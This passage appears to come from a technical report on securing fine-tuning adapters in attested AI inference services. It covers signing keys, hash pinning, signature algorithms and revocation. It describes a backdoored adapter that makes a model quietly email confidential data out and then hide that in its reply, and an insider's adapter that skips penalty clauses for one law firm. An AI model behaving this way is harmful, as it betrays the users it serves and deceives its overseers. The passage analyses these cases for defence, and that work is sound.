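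Clients usually leave the check to software from the operator. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) discusses Peer, a payment service that moved its verification into an Amazon enclave. On a phone, Peer supplies the program that checks the enclave, and a user can't tell from the outside whether the program skips the check. TLSNotary promotes a cryptographic alternative to enclaves and admits that it isn't neutral, but the point applies to any attested service.

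Frequent updates make careful review even less likely. Reviewing the example service's 200 weekly adapter updates at 20 minutes each would take an organisation 67 hours, more than one person's working week. Its staff would soon approve new measurements without reading them, or automate the approval.

Edgeless Systems' *Proxy configuration*, for version 1.4 of its Continuum AI service, describes a proxy, run by the client, that checked whether the service exactly matched a manifest of expected values. Whenever the check failed, the proxy downloaded a new manifest from a server that Edgeless controlled and tried again. Clients could pin a manifest by hand, but Edgeless advised against this in production because updates arrived continuously. A mismatch, which was supposed to warn the client, therefore normally led to an automatic update.

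Chrome runs a small language model on the user's device for some features. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, the browser checks for new LoRA weights every day. A web page that uses the model cannot query its version programmatically.

When a service adds many new adapters each week, a signature can give a client more usable information than a hash. A client can evaluate the statement "The operator's release team approved this" once and rely on it for months, but most clients cannot evaluate 200 unfamiliar hashes a week.

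But hashes are useful even if most clients never read them, because one organisation that does can notice a change and warn the rest. Records of them also help after an incident. Continuum's proxy kept a local log of each manifest it enforced and when, so a client could later work out which configuration had handled a particular prompt. Under a signature policy, the saved attestation reports would be the same before and after an adapter changed.

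Anyone who tests models needs this record too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats an attestation report as equivalent to a content hash for an AI service, on the grounds that any change in the configuration produces a different report. This equivalence holds if the configuration contains the hashes of the weights. If it contains only a signing key, an evaluator who tests version 42 on Monday can receive the same measurement from version 43 on Friday.

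Clients can also differ in how much they check. Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets a client state which releases it trusts. The client can name a code repository and accept any release from it that has a valid build record and a proof of freshness no more than seven days old by default. It can also require a version tag or the exact hash of one release. A hospital could require the exact hash while a small company using the same service accepts any release from the repository that passes the basic checks.

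### Reporting the hashes of loaded files

An operator can keep the signature policy and have the loader report the hash of each artifact it has loaded. Google's Confidential Space already includes the program image's hash in its token, so a data owner can accept any signed image and still record the exact one. However, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the special tags read by access rules on Amazon's cloud contain either the hash or the signing keys, never both in one token.

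For adapters, the loader could use the 64-byte field that AMD's attestation report leaves to software. On each request for a report, it would set

report data = H(nonce ‖ server's public key ‖ list of loaded adapters)

The client receives the list, recomputes the hash and compares it with the attested one. The nonce and the public key tie the list to this request and this connection. Cohere warns that the attestation details in its web app are not tied in this way.

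The loader can also record each change in an append-only register, where R is the register's value:

R := H(R ‖ event)

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture already does this for files. As Imamura describes, the kernel logs the hash of each file that its policy covers and adds the entry to a register, either in a virtual security chip or in one of Intel's runtime registers. A verifier replays the log, checks that it produces the register's value, and then judges the entries. In the example, each machine loads 200 new adapters a week, so a month's log has about 800 loads. Software can't remove an entry from the register without restarting the machine, which is an advantage over the report data field. If an attacker took over the loader on Thursday, Wednesday's entries would survive, though the attacker could prevent new ones from being recorded.

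Either kind of report is complete only if every adapter goes through the loader. An adapter sent directly to vLLM's own web interface would be missing from the loader's list, so the measured configuration has to let only the loader use that interface.

The adapter can also change between the report and the answer, so the server could include the hash of the adapter it used in every response and sign the response with a key that the attestation covers. If requests go through a router, the client attests only the router. Tinfoil's router picks the machine for each request, and also the model if the client sets it to `auto`. The machine would have to send the hash back through the router, and the client would have to check in the router's measured code that the router passes the hash on unchanged.

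A cautious client could also put the expected adapter hash in its request, so that the server refuses to answer with any other file. The client could then again refuse a changed adapter without affecting other clients. An organisation that uses three adapters would record three new hashes a week, instead of a new measurement every time any of the 200 adapters changed.

If a service that approves adapters by signature also reports their hashes, a client can tell exactly which weights are loaded. A client that saves the hashes can also check later whether the weights have changed. It still has to compare hashes with other clients to find out whether they get the same file.

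### One law firm gets a different adapter

Suppose ten of the 50 organisations, one of them a law firm, use customer 117's `contracts` adapter, now at version 42. An employee of the operator who has access to the signing key trains a copy of the adapter to overlook a certain kind of penalty clause, so that the law firm's contract reviews will miss it. The signed statement for the copy gives the same customer, adapter name, version and base model as the genuine one, and differs only in the file hashes.

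The host loads the copy on one machine and the genuine adapter on the other 39. It recognises the law firm's connections by their network address and sends them all to the machine with the copy. The loader there accepts the copy because the signature is valid and every field satisfies the policy. The law firm sees the measurement it recorded. The other nine organisations would report the same measurement if asked, because all 40 machines run the same software and policy. Ordinary test questions would probably not reveal the copy, since it misbehaves only on one kind of clause.

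Hash pinning would have stopped this attack or made it visible. The machine with the copy would need a different list, so its measurement would differ and the law firm's software would reject it. The employee could instead put both hashes on every machine's list, but then anyone reading the list would find two files for the same version of the same adapter. A law firm whose software accepts the latest published release would be less protected, because the operator could publish a release just for that machine.

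If the loader requires a log entry, the copy needs its own entry. Customer 117 can then see a second entry for version 42 that it didn't produce. The law firm can also see both entries, but it can't tell which file it is getting. The loader can't detect the conflict by itself, because an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but doesn't show whether another entry has the same name and version.

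If the service reports loaded hashes, the law firm can detect the attack by comparing its hash with that of any other organisation that uses the adapter. The comparison is less certain if the copy goes to more of them. Suppose three of the ten receive it. Two of the law firm's nine possible partners then have the same bad file, so a comparison with one randomly chosen partner misses the attack with probability 2/9, or 22%. Comparing with two partners misses it with probability

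2/9 × 1/8 ≈ 2.8%

and comparing with three can't miss it.

Two signed statements with different hashes for version 42 prove that someone with the key approved two different files as the same version. If the employee had labelled the copy version 43, the difference could look like a weekly update that had reached only some of the machines, and the law firm would have to compare again after the update should have finished.

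Apple's method of hiding a request's sender would make it harder to send the law firm's requests to a chosen machine. It helps less with an adapter that has few users, because the host could put the copy on all 40 machines and still affect only those users. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists the called model's name among the details an observer may see even when the prompt is secret. If the law firm were the adapter's only user, it would have no other organisation to compare with and would have to get the correct hash from customer 117, which trained the adapter.

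## Protecting the signing key and deciding what to sign

The employee in the law firm example already had access to the signing key. Anyone else who gains that access can do the same harm without changing the measurement that clients see. Under a signature policy, clients therefore depend on how the operator guards the key and on what it agrees to sign.

### Ways to get a file approved

An attacker has several ways to make the loaders accept a harmful adapter while the measurement stays the same, and they call for different defences:

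| Route | What happens | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the key | A thief copies the private key and signs files on any computer | Hardware that never releases the key |
| Control of the build pipeline | The pipeline requests a signature on a substituted file | A signer who gets the file's hash from another source |
| Change to the key's access rules | An administrator's account grants an outsider the right to sign | A key outside that administrator's control |
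| Change to a policy in a key broker | An administrator adds another public key | The policy's text or hash in the measured configuration |
| Insider | An employee signs a harmful file through the normal procedure | A second signature from someone else |
| Legal order | A court or agency makes the key holder sign | An approver who is not the operator |
| Forgery | An attacker breaks the signature algorithm | A stronger algorithm |

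A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that generates a private key and computes signatures internally, with no command that exports the key in readable form. An attacker who takes over a connected computer can't copy the key, but can send hashes to the HSM for signing as long as the access lasts. Those signatures remain valid after the operator removes the attacker.

The operator can shorten the time in which this is possible by keeping the HSM offline except when signing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a similar practice for owners of especially risky models, who would keep their decryption service offline until a machine needs it and log every use. If the operator of the example service signs adapters in one ten-minute session a day, the HSM is reachable for 70 of the 10,080 minutes in a week, or 0.7%. A finished adapter then waits 12 hours on average, as it does with daily hash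 lists, but no machine has to restart. The HSM's log should show 200 adapter signatures a week, and the operator should be able to explain any extra ones.

### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that exposes a model's weights without the attacker copying a key or breaking into a TEE. The model owner keeps encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and the decryption key in Amazon's key service. The attacker takes over the owner's administrator account, finds both, changes the key's access policy to gain permission to decrypt, and reads the weights.

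Their case concerns decryption, but a signing key in a cloud key service has the same kind of access policy. With the same account, an attacker could grant itself the right to sign, approve a harmful adapter and then restore the old policy. Anyone allowed to edit the policy can therefore sign, even if the policy doesn't name them. The operator should count them as key holders and send the cloud account's activity log to a separate account that the same administrator can't alter.

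The guide compares three places for a key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider can access it. This matters in an attested service, which treats the machine's host as a possible attacker. If the company hosting the machine also holds the signing key, it can approve any adapter and then load it.

A key service on the model owner's machine prevents the attack through the cloud account, but the owner then has to protect the keys, secure the network connection and verify attestation evidence correctly. The last option is to run the service inside a TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build on some confidential VMs because they have no safe place to keep the key during a restart.

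The owner's machine is more practical for signing than for decryption, because the operator needs a signing key only to approve something new, whereas the loaders need a decryption key whenever they start. A signing machine also doesn't need to accept connections from the loaders or check their attestation reports.

Guarding the signing key does not help if the pipeline submits the wrong file for signing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the build environment an attractive target, and cite a 2016 security talk showing that developers of Intel enclaves received their build tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone on the network path could have replaced the tools.

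For programs, the guide's remedy is a reproducible build, in which a second party repeats the build and compares the results. This rarely works for adapters because parallel arithmetic on GPUs can round differently each time, so training seldom produces identical bytes twice. But a second party can still supply the hash. When customer 117 finishes training, its software can hash the files and send the result to the signer separately from the files. An attacker would then have to tamper with both channels.

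### Several signers and separate keys

To see what separate keys achieve, suppose each signing key has a 2% chance of being stolen in any year. The figure is invented for comparison.

If the operator signs all 200 adapters with one key, there is a 2% chance that a thief can replace all of them. The average number of exposed adapters is 0.02 × 200 = 4 a year. If each customer signs with its own key, the average is the same, because 200 keys each have a 2% chance of exposing one adapter. The chance that at least one theft occurs rises to

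1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Separate customer keys therefore make key theft more frequent but much less damaging. This is usually better, but the operator needs a routine for handling stolen keys.

The loader can also require signatures from both the customer and the operator. If thefts of the two keys are independent, the probability that a thief can replace a given adapter is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the average number of exposed adapters falls from 4 a year to 0.08. The customer's signature shows where the file came from, while the operator's can show that it passed the service's tests. Neither party has to review the other's work by hand. The benefit disappears if customers store their keys on the operator's platform, since one intrusion could then take both.

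Keys should also differ by purpose. The operator signs adapters every day, so that key has to be easy to use. It signs a new base model only a few times a year, and can ask several people to come together for it. Suppose a policy requires k signatures from n people. To withstand a stolen keys, k must be more than a, and to keep working when b people are absent, n − k must be at least b. The smallest group is therefore

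n = a + b + 1, with k = a + 1

Requiring signatures from three of five people protects against the theft of two keys and still allows signing when two people are absent. The protection against theft assumes that a thief has to steal each key separately, which isn't true if all five keys are in one cloud account.

One signer should be the outside auditor chosen by the 50 organisations, because two signers employed by the same company can't protect clients from that company. The auditor can run an agreed set of automatic tests and sign only the files that pass, since it can't review 200 approvals a week by hand.

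### Orders to sign

A government can also demand a signature from the rightful key holder. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple would have had to write a weakened version of its operating system and sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple contested the order, and the Justice Department withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone.

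An HSM does not protect against a legal order to sign, because the key holder would operate it normally. A second approver in another country makes the order harder to carry out, since the authorities would need to compel both approvers. A required log entry would expose the signature, though a secrecy order might prevent the operator from explaining it. Under hash pinning, clients that record measurements themselves would notice a file added under such an order.

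### Keys that leaked

In 2023 an extortion group published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The firmware security company Binarly found private keys among them, including keys for signing the firmware of dozens of MSI products. The thieves could copy the keys because MSI kept them as ordinary files.

The following year Binarly disclosed a different failure, which it named PKfail. Hundreds of computer models trusted a test key that AMI, a firmware supplier, had created for its sample code. Manufacturers shipped the key's certificate in finished products even though it was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private key had appeared in a public code repository. An operator who builds a loader from an example project could make the same mistake by leaving the example's public key in the policy, so a reviewer should find out who holds the private half of every key in the measured configuration.

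The eMudhra case of October 2026 involved weak private keys rather than theft. eMudhra was one of the few Indian companies whose website certificates the major browsers trusted. Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the weak keys belonged to eight of its intermediate certificates, which it used to issue other certificates. The security researcher Scott Helme publicised the problem and showed that one of the keys, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four.

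For an elliptic curve key, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point

Q = d·G

where G is a fixed point that everybody knows. When d is large and random, finding it from Q should be infeasible. When d = 4, anyone can compute G, 2G, 3G and 4G, compare each with Q, and have the private key after four attempts. Attackers could then have issued a certificate for any website.

Two of the eight eMudhra certificate authorities exposed by weak keys were for signing code, according to India's cybersecurity agency (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). eMudhra said a faulty script had created the weak keys alongside the intended ones (Free Press Journal, 2026, *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*). The company found no evidence of misuse, but browsers blocked the certificates and it left the global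 market for website certificates.

A loader that checked only the algorithm and the key length would not have detected anything wrong with such a key. The operator can reduce the risk by generating keys inside an HSM with a tested source of randomness, and by having a second person compare the public key in the policy with the one the HSM reports. eMudhra also had good keys, so this comparison might have revealed that the wrong ones were in use.

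### Which signature algorithms to accept

An attacker who can break the signature algorithm doesn't need the private key. Several results in 2026, many found with AI systems, have changed which algorithms a loader can rely on.

RSA signatures are secure only if a large public number is hard to factor. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors, then factored an 896-bit number in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). It was the second factoring record in 16 days, but 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach for ordinary computers (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

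An attacker may be able to forge an RSA signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a September technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper both to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A loader should refuse 1,024-bit RSA without exception, since one forged approval is enough to get an adapter loaded.

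On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The announcement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, refers to recent discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They published no details but said that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

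Outsiders have had to infer which algorithms are weak. The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for certain algorithms, including Ed25519 and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521, but still allows P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for root keys. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys for intermediate certificates but still trust 2,048-bit RSA, although NIST estimates that P-256 is stronger. The security writer Bruce Schneier has said that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, but Petersson (2026) points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that this is second-hand.

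Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect them in the new advisory with or without an attack. He also thinks nobody needs to settle the question before acting, which is right for a loader. The public evidence against P-256 is circumstantial, but replacing the key takes only one change to the policy, and keeping it could let a stranger approve adapters.

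As of December 2026, a reasonable rule is:

| Algorithm | What the loader should do |
|---|---|
| ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard | Accept, and require for new keys |
| RSA with 3,072 bits or more, or P-384 | Accept together with ML-DSA, or alone until the signer can use ML-DSA |
| RSA with 2,048 bits | Accept only from a signer with no alternative, and set an end date |
| P-256 and Ed25519 | Reject |
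| RSA with 1,024 bits | Reject |
| Proposed schemes that are not yet standards | Reject |

The last row matters because a new algorithm can look sound until someone seriously tries to break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher working with an AI model found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, which was then among the remaining candidates in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures.

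Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because even finished post-quantum standards are young. A cautious operator can sign every adapter with both ML-DSA and P-384, so that a forger has to break both. The loader has to require both signatures, because if it accepts either one, a forger only has to break the weaker algorithm. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, so 200 a week add about 0.9 MB to 7 GB of adapters.

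The signing hardware may limit the choice of algorithm. Garrett notes that most trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers, support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 if they are more than a couple of years old. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on a disk, but few people know what breaking P-256 costs. An operator choosing a new HSM for a single signing key can avoid this tradeoff by buying one that supports ML-DSA, or at least P-384.

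The policy also needs to cover the other signatures the loader relies on, such as those on log tree heads, witness statements and Sigstore certificates. The fingerprint in Google's Confidential Space example belongs to a P-256 key, so anyone who copied the example would need to replace it.

The operator does not control which algorithm the hardware vendor uses to sign attestation evidence. AMD signs its attestation reports with P-384, but Intel's standard attestation for SGX and its confidential VMs has used P-256. If P-256 is broken, an attacker could forge Intel's evidence and defeat both hash pinning and every signature policy. Clients of a service on Intel hardware should therefore ask when Intel will change the algorithm.

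### A backdoored adapter

A sound algorithm and a well-guarded key show that the right party approved a file, but the approver may still have misjudged it. In September 2026 Red Hat reproduced an attack in which a small adapter makes a harmless model steal data. The security company Origin had first demonstrated the attack in *The Mole in the Model*.

The base model has about 500 million parameters and is publicly available. The adapter is 35 MB, the same size as each adapter in the running example, and took minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. It is meant to look like a useful assistant for drug researchers, with an email tool. When a prompt contains confidential drug data, the adapted model emails the data to an outside address and then writes an ordinary reply that doesn't mention the email. It behaves normally on other requests and still sends legitimate emails to colleagues.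 A search for suspicious words would find nothing, because the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase.

Red Hat ran four test prompts through the base model and then through the same model with the adapter. The email tool only wrote to a local file, and all the data was invented.

| Prompt | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague about a postponed meeting | No leak | No leak |
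| Answer a question about public information | No leak | No leak |
| Help write a report section using confidential data | No leak | Data emailed to the outside address |
| Summarise confidential data | No leak | Data emailed to the outside address |

Four prompts on one small model show that the attack works, but not how often it would succeed or how well it would transfer to a larger model. Red Hat also sells the security products that the article recommends, but the article's central point doesn't depend on them. If this adapter arrived from customer 117 and the operator signed it, the loader would find a valid signature, the right name and version, the right base model and matching hashes. It would load the file, and every log entry and hash report would be accurate.

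### What checks before signing can catch

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes with the customer's own | Files altered on the way to the signer | Harm already present when the customer made the hash |
| Inspecting the format, matrix sizes, α and base model | Executable code, an unsuitable base model, extreme settings | Harmful behaviour in ordinary-looking weights |
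| Screening the training data | Openly harmful examples | Examples written to pass the screen |
| Benchmarks for the intended task | Adapters that work badly | Backdoors that leave normal answers unchanged |
| Hostile test prompts, with a record of every tool call | Backdoors whose trigger the testers think of | Other triggers |

Antivirus programs can recognise known malware by its bytes, but Red Hat explains that a backdoor in weights has no such identifying pattern. Comparing the adapted model with the original isn't enough to find a backdoor either, because an adapter is supposed to change the model's behaviour and the reviewer still has to work out which changes are wrong.

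Screening the training data looks more promising, since people can read text but not weights. It works less well against an attacker who writes examples to pass the screen, then revises and resubmits any that are rejected.

Weekly updates give customers many attempts. Suppose that a screen lets through 1% of an attacker's harmful datasets, and that the attacker submits one a week. Over a year, the chance that at least one passes is

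1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

The operator can make screening more effective by telling rejected customers little about what failed and by treating repeated rejections as a warning about the customer or its account. Screening also requires access to the data, which a customer that encrypts its adapter may not want to give. In that case, the operator can at most run an agreed test program on the adapter inside a TEE.

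Testing the finished adapter has a similar limit. If a fraction f of the test prompts would set off the backdoor, then m independent prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 1/10,000, a test of a thousand prompts misses it about 90% of the time. To catch it with 95% probability, the operator needs about 30,000 prompts for each adapter, or 6 million a week for all 200. At one GPU-second per prompt, that would keep ten GPUs running continuously. An attacker could then choose a trigger ten times rarer with almost no extra effort, and the operator would need a hundred GPUs.

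Prompts aimed at likely harm are much more efficient than a random sample. Red Hat recommends a hostile test set that includes confidential-looking content and requests that should not lead to any tool call. A tester who tried either of Red Hat's own trigger prompts would have caught the backdoor, but only by recording the tool calls, because the replies looked normal. Customers can help by describing which subjects their adapters handle and which actions the adapters should never take.

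The operator should publish what it tests, because otherwise clients can't know what its signature means. The signed statement can include the hash of the test suite and the results, or the operator can publish attested audits of the kind Imamura proposes. Clients could then tell an adapter that passed 30,000 hostile prompts from one that passed only a format check.

Limits on the model's actions are the last defence against the backdoors that remain. Red Hat proposes blocking unexpected outgoing connections from the server. In many services, though, the model only requests a tool call and the client's application carries it out, so each of the 50 organisations has to set limits in its own software. In Red Hat's example, an email tool that accepted only the laboratory's own addresses would have stopped both leaks.

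## Withdrawing an approved artifact or a signing key

Suppose a backdoored adapter passes every check, the operator signs it, and customer 117 discovers the leak a day later. Deleting the file from the operator's storage isn't enough, because the host may have kept a copy. The signature on that copy is still valid, since it depends only on the file and the key pair, which haven't changed.

In the notation used earlier, the set S(t) of files that the key holder has signed never shrinks. The operator needs the loader to accept only

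S(t) \ W(t)

where W(t) is the set of withdrawn files. But W(t) can reach the loader only through a network and disks that the host controls. If the host blocks the notice, the loader receives exactly what it would receive on a day when the operator had withdrawn nothing.

The Update Framework's *Security*, a guide to attacks on software updaters, describes two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the updater has already received. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the same files, so the updater does not detect that newer ones exist.

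### Removing a hash from a pinned list

To withdraw an artifact under hash pinning, the operator publishes a configuration without its hash, restarts the machines and gives clients the new measurement. The withdrawal takes effect for each client when its software stops accepting the old measurement. Until then, a hostile host can leave one machine running with the old list, or start another from the old configuration, and the attestation report will still be genuine. The method needs no clock and no notice to the loader, because each client enforces the change on its own computer.

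In an urgent withdrawal, clients should delete the old measurement first, even though some connections will be refused. For ordinary updates, *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, recommends an overlap during which clients accept both measurements, with a return to accepting only the old version if the rollout fails. In an urgent withdrawal, that overlap gives the host time to send requests to a machine that still has the harmful adapter.

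The operator should also release the withdrawal separately from other changes. If it goes out with the week's 200 new adapters and one of those breaks the service, the operator would normally restore the old list, which still includes the backdoored file.

A customer that encrypts its adapter can block new access to it without the operator's help. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a rule that releases a key only if the attestation report contains one exact policy hash. Customer 117 could delete such a rule to stop any machine that starts later from getting the key to its adapter, but machines that already have the key would keep it.

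### Deny lists and Secure Boot

A deny list contains hashes that the loader must refuse even if the signature is valid. UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on the software that starts most PCs, has relied on one for years. The firmware stores trusted certificates and hashes in a database named `db` and forbidden ones in `dbx`. Microsoft mostly revokes individual hashes, because each of its certificates typically covers a year's worth of other companies' boot software, and revoking one would usually block far too much.

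In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the widely used GRUB bootloader that affected many versions signed by many organisations. The response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to `dbx`, taking up 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available, according to *SBAT.md* in the documentation for shim, a small program that starts GRUB on Linux machines.

These figures are consistent. Each hash entry is 48 bytes, 32 for the hash and 16 for an owner identifier, so 150 entries take 7.2 kB. That leaves about 0.9 kB for each certificate, which is a normal size. With earlier revocations, the list could reach almost 15 kB, or 47% of the space. The remaining space was enough for one more event on the scale of BootHole but not for two.

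An attested loader has much more memory than PC firmware. If the operator denied every replaced adapter version, the deny list would grow by 10,400 × 32 bytes, or 333 kB, a year. A server can easily hold that much, although it is almost three times the size limit for an Azure execution policy.

Space is therefore a minor problem for adapters, but a deny list has two more serious problems. It blocks only the exact files it lists, so a thief with the signing key can change one bit of a backdoored adapter, sign it again and get it loaded. The loader also needs a current copy of the list. If the list is part of the measured configuration, every addition changes the measurement, and if the loader downloads it, the host can supply an outdated copy.

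### Minimum versions

The developers of shim and Microsoft responded to the shortage of space with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each signed boot program contains the names of its components with a generation number for each, which developers raise when they fix a security flaw. The machine stores the lowest number it will accept for each component. One sample update in the documentation is only 35 bytes long:

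```
sbat,1
shim,1
grub,2
grub.fedora,2
```

The third line blocks every GRUB below generation 2, whoever built it. The fourth applies only to Fedora's version of GRUB. A later revocation raises these numbers instead of adding entries, so the list grows with the number of components, not the number of bad files.

Adapters could have the same two levels. An entry such as `customer-117.contracts,43` would block versions 1 to 42 of one adapter. A shared entry such as `adapters,2` could withdraw every adapter produced by a faulty training tool. The operator would then re-sign the unaffected adapters with the higher number.

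A minimum version number can't block a bad version while still allowing an older one. If version 42 is harmful and version 41 was good, the operator has to re-sign version 41's files as version 43, and only then raise the minimum to 43. If the operator raises the minimum first, the customer has no adapter until the new signature is ready.

If the minimum is in the measured policy, as in Azure's import statements, raising it brings back the restarts and client updates of a pinned list. The cost depends on how often the operator does this:

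| When the operator raises a minimum | Changes a year | Machine restarts | Client updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time a new version replaces an old one | 10,400 | 416,000 | 520,000 |
| Once a week for all adapters | 52 | 2,080 | 2,600 |
| Only to withdraw a harmful version (1 in 1,000) | About 10 | 400 | 500 |

In the first two rows, signatures take exactly as much work as pinned lists that ship one at a time or in weekly batches. They save work only in the third row, where the operator leaves the minimum unchanged for most of the year. After a year without a change, the host may have 52 versions of one adapter to choose from. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but its order of magnitude matters more than its exact value.

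A minimum also has no effect on software that doesn't check it. In February 2026 the security company ESET reported 11 old versions of shim that Microsoft had signed and that most PCs still accepted. All were version 0.9 or earlier, and shim didn't check the SBAT minimum until version 15.3. An attacker could copy one onto a machine together with a GRUB that SBAT had already blocked, and the machine would start both. Microsoft had to block the 11 versions by adding their hashes to `dbx`, which it did on 9 June, 113 days after the report.

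A loader without a version check would be like an old shim. The operator should include the check in the first release. Otherwise, a hostile host can start an earlier loader that lacks it, and clients have to reject that loader's measurement.

The old shims had another flaw that an adapter loader could easily share. The code that checked for revoked certificates and the code that verified the signature read the signature's length from two different places in the file. An attacker could change one of the two lengths so that the revocation check examined meaningless data while the signature check still passed. An adapter loader should parse the signed statement once and use the result for every check.

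### Expiry dates

The signed statement can include an expiry date, so that an approval ends unless the operator renews it. A host that blocks every message can then keep a withdrawn adapter in service only until that date. The loader needs the correct time and has to check the date for adapters already in memory as well as new ones.

Secure Boot's firmware doesn't check whether certificates have expired. Microsoft's main certificate for other companies' boot software expired on 27 June 2026, but ESET explains that files signed with it still start unless `dbx` blocks them.

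With approvals that last 24 hours, the operator of the example service would sign at least 1,400 statements a week instead of 200. Signing them takes very little computation, but someone or something has to use the key every day. Expiry dates also don't put versions in order, so if the approvals for versions 41 and 42 are both still valid, the host can choose either one.

### Signed manifests and The Update Framework

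A manifest here is a signed list of everything currently approved, with a version number and an expiry date. The loader accepts an adapter only if its hash is in the manifest, so the operator withdraws an adapter by leaving it out of the next manifest. The loader refuses any manifest that has expired or has a lower version number than the highest it has seen.

The manifest contains the same information as a pinned list and, for 200 adapters, would also take up 46 KB. But it is outside the measured configuration, so the operator can change it without restarting machines or notifying clients. Each renewal takes one signature instead of 200.

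The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software updaters, extends this idea. Its design began in 2009 and built on research that found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. The last column shows one way to assign these roles in the example service.

| Role | What it signs | Possible use in the example |
|---|---|---|
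| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Three of five people, offline, every 90 days |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of approved files | The daily signing session, valid for 7 days |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of all the targets lists | The daily signing session, valid for 7 days |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | An automated process every 12 hours, valid for 24 hours |

The targets role can delegate part of its authority. Customer 117 could sign a list for only its own adapters, and the operator could revoke that authority by publishing a new list without the delegation.

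The measured configuration contains a first version of the root file. From there, the loader does the following:

1. It downloads newer root files one at a time. Each must have enough signatures both from the keys in the previous version and from its own. The last one must not have expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp and checks its signature and expiry date. The version number must not be lower than the stored one.
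3. It downloads the snapshot, compares its hash with the one in the timestamp, and checks its signature and expiry date. No targets list may have a lower version than before.
4. It downloads the targets list, checks the signature, expiry date and version against the root file and the snapshot, and then checks the adapter's hash.

The version numbers prevent a rollback, and the short-lived timestamp limits a freeze to 24 hours. The snapshot prevents the host from combining an old list for customer 117 with current lists for everyone else.

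The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process renews the timestamp day and night, so it is easier to steal than the others. The split limits the harm because that key can't approve any file, and the specification therefore describes the risk from its theft as minimal. The risk is greater in an attested service, where the host is a possible attacker and can gain from a delay. With the timestamp key, the host could keep signing new timestamps for an old snapshot and extend the freeze from 24 hours until the snapshot expires at seven days.

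Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That view is reasonable for a laptop that downloads packages over many networks, but the threat is central for an attested service, because a loader in a TEE gets every byte through a single host that may be hostile.

Requiring version numbers to rise makes a fast-forward attack possible. A thief with the right keys could publish a list with a very high version number, and loaders would then reject the operator's real lists as too old. TUF handles this by having the updater delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file replaces the keys used to sign them. A loader with its own manifest format needs a similar way to reset the number.

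### What a newly started TEE doesn't know

TUF's rollback check compares a new file with the stored one, "if any", and a TEE that has just started has no stored file. The specification tells updaters to save each file to permanent storage, but in a confidential VM the host controls the disk. A running loader can keep the highest version number in protected memory, but the host can erase it by restarting the machine.

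Encrypting the saved number doesn't prevent rollback. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that old data still passes its authentication check, and that rolling back model weights can bring back a backdoor. Intel gives the same warning about the usual Linux tools for disk encryption and integrity, and recommends network storage outside the attacker's control if rollback is a concern.

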